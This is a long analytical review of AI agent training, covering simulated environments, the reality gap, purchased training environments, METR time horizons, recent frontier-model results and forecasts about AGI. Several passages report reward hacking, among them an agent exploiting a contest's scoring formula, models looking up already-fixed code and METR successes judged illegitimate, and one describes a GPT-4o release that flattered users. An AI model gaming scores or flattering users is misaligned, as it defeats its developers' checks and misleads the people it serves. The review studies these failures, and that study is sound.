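For computer use, the simulator can be a language model. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) describes DreamGym, in which a model reasons step by step about how a website or other environment would respond to the agent's action. The model draws on a store of real recordings and invents new tasks of suitable difficulty. On WebArena, a set of website tasks poorly suited to reinforcement learning, DreamGym outperformed every alternative by over 30%. Agents trained entirely in the simulator improved further when they continued in the real environment, and they needed far fewer real interactions.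 The simulator may save little computation, but it lets the agent practise without waiting for real websites or damaging anything on them.

### From simulated robots to real ones

A physical robot practises in real time, wears out, and often needs a person to put objects back after each attempt. In a physics simulation, thousands of copies can practise at once and start again instantly. However, simulated friction, motors and camera images never match the real ones exactly, a difference engineers call the *reality gap*, so a robot that succeeds in simulation may fail outside it.

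One way to reduce the gap is to make the simulated images look more real. Another is *domain randomisation*, which changes properties such as weight, friction and lighting from one episode to the next. The robot learns to cope with the whole range, so the real world is one more variation. OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl, learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube this way, without any learning on the real hand. The simulator didn't have to be exact, but people still had to model the hand and the cube and choose suitable ranges. Soft objects such as cloth and food are harder to model than a cube.

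Google DeepMind's robot models also learn from real recordings. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes training on data from several kinds of robot, so that a skill recorded on one can help another. In November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* introduced the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the new model's success rate on over 200 real tasks was 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists larger gains on some individual tasks, including a rise from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

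Google DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and arranged them in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and fell only slightly on the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

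This result is a good sign for moving skills from a practice area to a factory. But it doesn't measure the reality gap or show how much real practice simulation has replaced, because the reports don't state whether the robot practised in simulation or how much real-world data the model used. The companies also haven't disclosed how many trials the 96% is based on.

Even a robot trained entirely in simulation needs to be tested in the real world. If it succeeds about half the time, measuring its success rate to within 1.4 percentage points takes about 5,000 trials. At two minutes each, these trials would take one robot a week of continuous work, and a generalist robot would need tests in many kitchens or workshops. Google DeepMind (2026) used both simulated tests and real robots to evaluate Gemini Robotics On-Device 2.

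### Missing features and misleading scores

An agent can learn the right decisions from an inaccurate stand-in for a slow environment, as long as the errors don't change which action is best. If a simulated online shop overstates every profit by 20%, the most profitable decision in the simulator is still the most profitable one in reality. But if the simulator leaves out returned goods, the agent may learn to sell shoddy products, because they cost less and no simulated customer sends them back.

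SandMLE's small data sets could cause this kind of mistake. A large neural network trained on 150 examples will often memorise them, so simpler methods tend to win, though the large network may be better with millions of examples. An agent that has practised only on miniatures could learn to avoid large networks, and the 90-second limit would encourage this too. Judging by the medals, the benefits of practice seem to have outweighed this problem, but it could get worse if agents train on miniatures for much longer.

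A learned simulator's errors accumulate over long episodes, just as an agent's mistakes do. If the simulator makes a serious mistake in one in every 1,000 predictions, a 10,000-step episode will almost certainly contain one. Learned simulators are therefore least reliable for long tasks, unless they can correct their errors or skip most of the small steps.

An agent can also score well in a stand-in environment without doing the intended task. Yang and colleagues saw this in a contest to find the words in a tweet that express its sentiment. Their agent was supposed to write a program that trained a model to find those words, but it wrote one that used the contest's scoring formula to search the test tweets for the best phrase, without any machine learning.

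The researchers had to guard against other shortcuts when they added faster feedback. Yang and colleagues gave partial credit when a program printed messages such as "loaded data". A separate, unchanging copy of the model inserted these messages, because the agent could otherwise have learned to print them without loading anything. Tian and Yang found that penalizing running time would reward programs for crashing immediately, so they gave every failed program the penalty for using the full time limit, plus a large additional penalty.

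Small test sets could also let an agent earn some of its reward by submitting many times rather than by writing better programs. SandMLE instructs the agent to grade its submission and keep improving it until the score is acceptable. Suppose a contest has 40 test examples and the agent's programs each get 70% right on average. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from chance alone. If the agent makes ten submissions and the luck in each is independent, the best will score about 11 points too high on average. In the road-damage contest, the silver and gold thresholds are only 13 points apart, although that contest uses a different kind of score. The real effect is probably smaller, because submissions to the same contest tend to share mistakes.

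A learned simulator can have both missing features and misleading scores, so training can favour actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Hafner and colleagues reduced this risk by penalising Dreamer 4 for departing too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. The penalty keeps the agent in situations like those the simulator was trained on, but makes it harder to discover a strategy that no recorded player used.

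They also avoided training the simulator on too many successes. Half of their training data was recordings of players completing one of the chosen tasks, which were useful for imitation. They trained the simulator only on the other half, which they had not selected for success, because it might otherwise have made success look too easy. A simulator of companies would have the same problem if it learned mainly from the histories of companies that survived.

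### How much slow data a stand-in needs

Building an accurate stand-in requires data from the slow environment it replaces, so this approach can't avoid slow experience altogether. Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of human play, DreamGym started with real recordings, and even SandMLE began with 60 real contests. But the developer may have to collect the data only once, and an agent can then practise in the stand-in many times. If a developer records 1,000 shops for a year and trains a simulator on the results, an agent could practise for a million simulated years.

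Not all of those recordings need to include actions of the kind the agent takes. When Hafner and colleagues gave their world model the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions were nearly as accurate, on two measures of image quality, as when it had all the actions. In another test, they supplied actions for only one of Minecraft's three dimensions, which differ in their landscapes and materials. In the other two, the model still got about 80% of the benefit it would have had from knowing the actions there. But it had seen videos of those two dimensions, and a model trained without them made poor predictions there. If this carries over to real work, a model could learn a lot from ordinary recordings of an activity, but it would still need recordings of each new kind of place.

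More recordings don't help a simulator predict the effects of actions that nobody has tried, such as charging a price that no shop has charged. Recorded decisions can also mislead about causes. If shops usually cut prices when demand is falling, a simulator trained on their records might predict that price cuts reduce sales. Some experiments in the real environment would correct this, but each would take as long as its consequences take to appear.

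A developer could therefore train the agent in the stand-in, test its new policy in the real environment, use the results to correct the stand-in, and repeat. If each real trial takes a month, five rounds would require five months of waiting, compared with 83 years for 1,000 sequential updates on month-long episodes. That saving depends on five rounds being enough, which none of these experiments tested for a task with month-long consequences.

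How long the data stay useful depends on how much the environment changes. A metal bracket will fall into a bin the same way next year, so recordings of it can be used for many generations of robots. Customers' preferences change, partly in response to what companies sell them, so a simulated market would need new data for as long as agents trained in it. This supports Reed's argument about products and elections more than it supports a general claim that slow practice is necessary.

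## What deployed frontier models show

Most of the experiments so far used small models because researchers could control what those models trained on. Developers train frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, on a far greater variety of tasks and with far more computation. These models are therefore a better test of whether a very large number of fast tasks is enough. But developers disclose little about this training, so it is often unclear whether a model transferred a skill from other tasks or trained on it directly.

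### The tasks developers buy

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that build training environments for them. Environments for mathematics and programming came first and are still the most plentiful. Office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is now a major area of growth. Barber and Denain's examples include a copy of Airbnb's website, in which the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and an imitation Bloomberg terminal, in which it has to calculate how fast several companies grew over five years. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

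Such environments are expensive to build but cheap to run. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is far less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

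These environments simulate office software but few of the consequences of office work. For example, an agent can learn to file the expenses for a client dinner correctly, but it won't find out whether the dinner helped win the contract.

Developers' criteria for choosing tasks also favour fast ones. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, since a model that always fails has nothing to learn from. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts produce at least one success about 73% of the time, and 128 attempts do so 92% of the time. A model can easily make 128 attempts at a task in a copy of Slack, but 128 attempts at launching a product would require 128 products and a long time.

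The interviewees' main worry was *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Building a grader that resists such tricks takes many rounds of testing, even for programming. This gives developers another reason to buy tasks with clear right answers.

One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. If training on mathematics and code had already taught models to do office work well, developers would have less reason to pay for copies of office software to train them on. However, developers may buy these copies because training a skill directly is cheaper than waiting for it to transfer.

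### Learning from live use

Developers can also learn from what happens when people use their products. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and can turn its users' data into training tasks. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), Cursor described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the company wants the model to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

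0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed between one and a half and two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

Training on whether users accept or reject code suggestions happens in the real world, yet it is fast to evaluate because users decide within seconds. Running the environment costs the model's developer nothing extra, since customers are using the product anyway. The score doesn't include whether the accepted code caused a fault six months later.

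In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users can rate an answer immediately, but they may not learn for months that it was bad advice.

Laboratory science would provide slower feedback. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think product companies in such partnerships often help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the details. Training on laboratory software also differs from training on experimental results, and it is unclear whether any frontier developer rewards a model for outcomes that take months to appear.

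Much of the relevant evidence is confidential. Developers build some environments themselves partly to hide their training priorities, and the companies that sell environments often don't know whether a customer uses them for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation. Outside evaluators who get access can't always publish what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. An outsider who sees a model do something new therefore has to guess how much it was trained on that kind of task.

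### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how well models handle long work. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then has a model attempt the tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The curve can be written as

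P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds in 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

METR's most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

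The horizon used to grow more slowly, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little over threefold a year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Even people who expected fast progress have had to revise their forecasts upward. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

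The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

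The measurement is least certain for long tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Reward hacking also affects these tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on them illegitimate.

The time horizon also covers a narrow range of work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the measure's tasks are limited to programming and AI research. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that they are well defined, self-contained and easily verified. Until METR added more open-ended tasks in November, the time horizon therefore measured performance on long tasks that were easy to grade, the kind developers can most easily train on.

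### Did short training tasks hold models back?

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts from Cotra's effective horizon length and argues that models did much worse on long tasks than on short ones because training consists almost entirely of short tasks. Its rough guess is that 90% of training is predicting the next token, 9% is simple programming problems and short essays, and 1% is everything else. Developers choose such tasks because they are easy to grade and take little time or compute.

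People, by contrast, grow up practising tasks of many lengths, including friendships, term papers and hobbies. According to AI Futures, they also have two deeper advantages. Evolution shaped them through hundreds of millions of years of long tasks such as finding mates, and they can learn from a few examples. A model might need a billion examples, which would take ten billion hours to play through if each were a ten-hour video game.

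Later progress was faster than this account might suggest. When AI Futures wrote, the best models could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability and tasks of about an hour with 50% reliability. At one doubling every seven months, going from one hour to a 40-hour working week should take about 37 months, but it took about 20. AI Futures had allowed for this. It thought the doubling time might be as short as three months, and it expected growth to speed up as models learned general skills for managing long projects, such as planning and keeping notes.

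*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, makes this growth look more impressive. It found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The increase from an hour to a week took place entirely above that range.

It is harder to tell whether models improved because they practised longer tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees described growing interest in such tasks, which fits the AI Futures explanation. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster growth to developers' increased spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets. But better performance on short tasks could also have produced much of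 the gain. Under Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model can complete tasks 40 times as long if its error rate per step falls to a fortieth of what it was. Developers could achieve that by training on short problems, if models also learn to keep track of their work.

The AI Futures explanation also conflates how long a task takes a human with how long it takes to evaluate an agent on it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that recent models finished eight-hour tasks in under two hours. At that speed, a 40-hour week of human work would take an agent less than ten hours, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But founding a company, another of AI Futures' examples, would still take years however fast the agent thought. Progress since 2025 has shown that the explanation was too pessimistic about long software projects, but the claim about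 companies, political campaigns and wars remains untested.

A reviewer of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, similarly thinks the most important question about a month-long task is whether a test can check the result. The reviewer predicts that within five years some model will succeed half the time on month-long tasks that can be checked this way.

### New games, proteins and a humanoid

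Models have recently done well on several tasks that seem far from mathematics and code. The significance of these results depends mainly on whether developers could have trained the models on similar tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of the games, and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

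This remarkable rise in eight months is good evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules, which is part of general intelligence. But the games are fast to evaluate, and a developer that wanted a better score could have a program generate thousands of similar ones, as GlyphBench and XLand did for their own experiments. If OpenAI did this, the result shows transfer from one set of puzzle games to another; otherwise, it shows transfer from something much less similar. OpenAI's rivals also made progress, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 79% on the standard set-up, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because all the developers had the same eight months and the same incentive.

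The protein results come closer to work that is slow to evaluate, because only a laboratory can confirm that a design succeeds. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins that would attach to a chosen target molecule. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about one design in nine worked. This rate is useful to a laboratory that can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, ten designs include at least one success 69% of the time, and twenty do so 90% of the time.

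GPT-6.2 could have learned a lot about proteins without any laboratory feedback. Biologists have published many protein structures and sequences, and existing software can quickly predict whether two proteins are likely to bind. A developer could use those predictions as a verifiable reward, which would make protein design a fast task with a stand-in environment. Specialised models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates in OpenAI's tests, so the 11% doesn't measure the general model alone. The result suggests that an agent can succeed at some laboratory work without months of its own trial and error if other people's experiments have already produced good data and simulators.

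In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. Moving a body is very different from writing a proof, and a model that can do both looks more general than a chess program. However, physics simulators for robots are fast and freely available, so the model may well have practiced on similar tasks. The test also ran only in simulation, so it didn't measure the reality gap.

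None of these three results separates the effect of fast practice from that of what the model read in pretraining, and the two are even harder to separate in a commercial model than in the small ones described earlier. Together, the results still count against the idea that models can do only what they have practised in almost the same form. The blogger kruer (2026) defends a similar idea in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, arguing that models generalise well only within a small neighbourhood of their training tasks, and that small changes to a familiar kind of task can make them fail outright or cheat. For this to fit the results above, developers must have trained their models on unfamiliar games, protein design and robot control. They may well have, but each new success makes the neighbourhood larger, and a large enough neighbourhood would cover most cognitive work.

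### Long proofs and quick checks

In 2026, frontier models also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. These proofs are the best evidence that training on fast-to-evaluate tasks can produce agents that do long and original work. To prove a hard conjecture, a model has to choose among many approaches, invent intermediate results and keep them consistent over a very long argument. It can't recall the proof from a textbook, because no textbook contains it.

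A finished proof can be quick to check even when the problem has been open for decades. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on October 18 OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. By the next day the proof had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

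Lean can also check parts of a proof, such as an intermediate result that a model has conjectured and proved, long before the whole argument is complete. This doesn't show whether the result will be useful, so a mathematician still has to make decisions whose value becomes clear only later. But after a wrong choice, the model can abandon the approach and start again, having lost only computation, whereas a manager who has fired the wrong engineer can't go back and choose differently.

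kruer calls mathematics the best possible case for an agent working to a precise specification. In his example, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, mathematicians had already spent decades refining the statement to prove. Other fields rarely have anything like that. According to kruer, a typical project to design a computer processor has about three times as many people specifying and checking the design as making it, and in many projects the specification changes as the builders learn more. Where this is true, an automatic grader may cost more than the work it grades.

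This argument explains why success in mathematics may not carry over to a company with vague goals. The abilities models use to write proofs could still be useful there, since breaking a problem into parts and noticing that an approach has failed are valuable in most jobs. Only tests on such jobs can show whether models apply these skills there.

### Work without an automatic score

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

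METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so models are improving at open-ended work too. The gap could still be growing if they are improving faster at tasks that are easy to verify, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

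*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their own jobs. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well agents perform inside a company. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI reported success rates, which are summarised in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training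 runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

That last figure doesn't fit neatly with a simple divide between verifiable and open-ended work. Inference code should be fairly easy to score, because tests can measure whether it runs correctly and how fast. Agents may fail because the code is large and unusual, or because they lack knowledge that the company's engineers never wrote down.

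Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates of the horizons METR would measure for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

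This figure and the 46% success rate on tasks of around three hours together suggest a rough explanation. Both fit METR's formula if h, the horizon at 50% success, is about 2.3 hours and β is about 0.57. That horizon would be about a seventeenth of the working week that METR reports. The low β is more interesting, because it means that success depends only weakly on task length. If agents failed at real tasks mainly because the tasks were long, they would rarely fail at short ones. They seem to fail for other reasons too, such as unclear instructions, missing context or a request that nobody could fulfil.

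Naam's comparison has weaknesses. METR didn't measure most of these models, so he inferred their horizons from an index of other benchmarks. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Employees may also delegate harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Some of the gap comes from standards that automatic tests don't check. Software maintainers rejected about half of the models' SWE-bench bug fixes that had passed all the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. A maintainer can see these faults in minutes, and experts could judge METR's test designs and the CRUX papers within hours or days. These failures are therefore evidence that models struggle with tasks that are expensive to grade, but they are little evidence about tasks whose results take years. Developers could pay experts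 to grade more attempts, or train models to imitate the experts' judgements, without waiting for results in the outside world.

Simulated businesses test the opposite combination, delayed consequences with an automatic score. In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, order stock and set prices, and is scored on the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. So a model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks was profitable but far from expert, even though the simulator left out most of what makes a real business hard. Because a simulated year passes quickly, a developer could also train on tasks like this one, and a high score from a newer model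 would raise the same question as ARC-AGI-3.

Forecasts are easy to score once the event has happened, but that can take months. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the best language model on its benchmark, ForecastBench, had an average error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, so lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued. Developers can avoid much of this wait by training a model on questions about events that happened after its pretraining text ended, since the answers are already known and its forecasts can be scored immediately. This works because a forecast doesn't change the event. It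 wouldn't work for a manager's decisions, because the records contain only the results of what the company did, not what would have happened if the model had decided differently.

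## Expert arguments and forecasts on how AGI will be built

Frontier models have become very capable by training mostly on fast tasks, but experts disagree about whether more of the same will lead to AGI. They have proposed four main routes, which make different demands on training environments:

- Train a model on varied fast tasks until it can learn anything else from a few examples. The tasks have to teach general ways of learning, but none of them has to resemble a real job.
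- Build an environment for every valuable skill. Each skill needs a fast copy of the work and a grader that the model can't trick.
- Automate AI research first, and let the automated researchers solve whatever problems remain. Only AI research has to be fast to evaluate.
- Put agents to work and train them on the results. The workplace is then the environment, and feedback comes as slowly as it does for people.

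Developers can follow all of these routes at once, and to some extent they do. Experts disagree about which of them could be enough to reach AGI.

### Training in advance or learning on the job

The main argument for relying on varied fast tasks is still the analogy with GPT-3. Reed says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also fell back on a comparison with early language models when an interviewer pressed him on how well reinforcement learning generalises. Reed thinks developers would have shown better evidence by now if they had it.

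In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, which covers AI, argued that developers' spending on training environments is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is near. People don't have to practice with every program they might use before they start work. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job the same way, there is little point in training them beforehand to use Excel or a web browser, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close.

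Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked what makes the biologist valuable. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and her work includes many other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a separate training pipeline for each task would cost more than it saved.

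Patel also infers from the training environments that developers expect models to keep generalising poorly. He argues that a company expecting to automate AI research soon would have no reason to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides, because an automated researcher doesn't need to make them. This inference is weak, because customers will pay for slides now, and that revenue can fund the research. Patel's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a model learns to learn on the job by practising many separate skills.

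One reply to Patel is that teaching a model a skill once and then copying the model is more efficient than having each copy learn the skill separately at each company. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular company.

A stronger reply is that reinforcement learning might automate most jobs within about a decade, even if the resulting models are not AGI and learn far less efficiently than people. A developer could repeatedly look for valuable skills that its models lack, build environments that train those skills, and add the environments to the next training run. AI already writes some of the code for such pipelines, so they should get faster. The developer and its pipeline together might learn a new profession faster than a person can, although no single model could.

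Whether building a training environment for each skill would eventually lead to AGI depends on how the cost of adding a skill changes. Suppose the first skill costs $1 million. If every other skill costs the same, 10,000 skills cost $10 billion. If each skill makes the next one 0.1% cheaper to teach, the total can never exceed $1 billion, and the 10,000th skill costs about $45. By then the model would need very little training to learn new work, so the developer would no longer have to build an environment for every skill. Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether the cost is falling this way.

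### How much better environments can do

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected better reinforcement learning environments to sustain the trend in AI progress, not break it. Some people expect a sudden jump in capability once developers replace badly made environments with good ones, but he thinks better environments already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many such advances, each of which seems huge to the people working on it, and progress would slow without them. He counts only about two advances in 20 years that clearly broke the trend, and he is unsure about one of them.

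Money probably isn't the main obstacle to building environments for most occupations, judging by Greenblatt's figures. He thought a large developer could reasonably spend $1 billion on them, which would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each. If an occupation needed 1,000 environments, $10 billion would cover 1,000 occupations. Environments for the knowledge that Patel emphasises would cost much more. If a million companies each had ten unusual procedures, building one for each procedure would take 10 million environments and $100 billion, and the environments would go out of date whenever the procedures changed.

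Models could reduce these costs by building environments themselves. Greenblatt guessed that a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80% reliability before it could build environments mostly alone, and he expected models to reach that level in about three years. He saw no reason for a sudden jump at that point, since less capable models would already have been helping.

Progress since then has been faster than the trend he described. Extending that trend, he wrote that models would be able to do half of month-long, easily checked tasks in about three years, or by 2028. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its latest rate, it will reach 167 hours, a month of work, around the middle of 2027. The faster progress doesn't refute his argument about environments, because something else may have caused it.

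Some tasks are hard to turn into training environments however much a developer spends. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested to Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. It's easy to check whether an agent has bought something on Amazon, but Amazon would block an agent that tried the same purchase a thousand times in parallel. With a programming project, a developer can make hundreds of identical copies, so if one attempt succeeds and another fails, the agent's actions must have made the difference.

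Trading shares for a day is verifiable but not grindable. The agent gets its score that evening, but nobody can replay the day to find out whether it traded well or the market happened to rise. Patel calls his theory naive, since he doesn't work at an AI company, but the problem he describes is separate from latency and the cost of simulation. If an environment can't be reset, an agent may learn slowly even when feedback is quick and free.

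### Automating AI research first

In December 2025, Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. He argued that using many of them wouldn't make up for what each one lacked. By November 2026, he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts superintelligence by 2030 and thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away.

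Mathematics persuaded Patel because models have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, even though there is little evidence that they can ask deep questions or found new areas of study. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, so a solved problem is only part of what they want. AI developers mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and they can measure that. Patel therefore thinks that trying huge numbers of combinations of known ideas would be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. He cites the example of AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

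Patel also gives evidence that this kind of automation has begun. Over the summer of 2026, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. These figures measure how much work companies give to AI, not how much this will improve the next model.

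One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't game. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answers that researchers could score how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on data from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

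All of these can be scored without waiting for events in the outside world. This makes them practical, but none measures how well a model learns from a decision whose results take a year to appear. Patel responds that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also generates images well. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and the method now helps in many other fields. This is good evidence that a learning method can work in fields it wasn't designed for, but those fields already had data or quick scores for the method to learn from.

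The importance of data could be a problem for researchers who work only inside a datacentre. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs. Patel replies that the data improved mainly because AI researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which didn't require expertise in other fields. That seems right for pretraining, where there was plenty of text to filter, but it doesn't address Reed's argument that for many jobs the necessary records don't exist.

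Two forecasters disagree about this in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. After that, he expects models' inefficient learning to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns fast from all kinds of experience.

Ege Erdil, a Mechanize co-founder now at Google DeepMind, doubts that better research alone can produce such rapid progress with fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Erdil expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by next year, but his median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently thinks models will still lack a lot after they have mastered games.

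Nathan Lambert (2026) suggests in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that people inside AI companies are so much more optimistic because they see models rapidly getting better at engineering, which used to take up most of their time. He agrees that models will be superhuman at running large GPU clusters within a few years, but thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models very different in kind. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a similar future, in which AI is vastly better than people at mathematics for several years but still worse at most office jobs.

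### Learning from deployment

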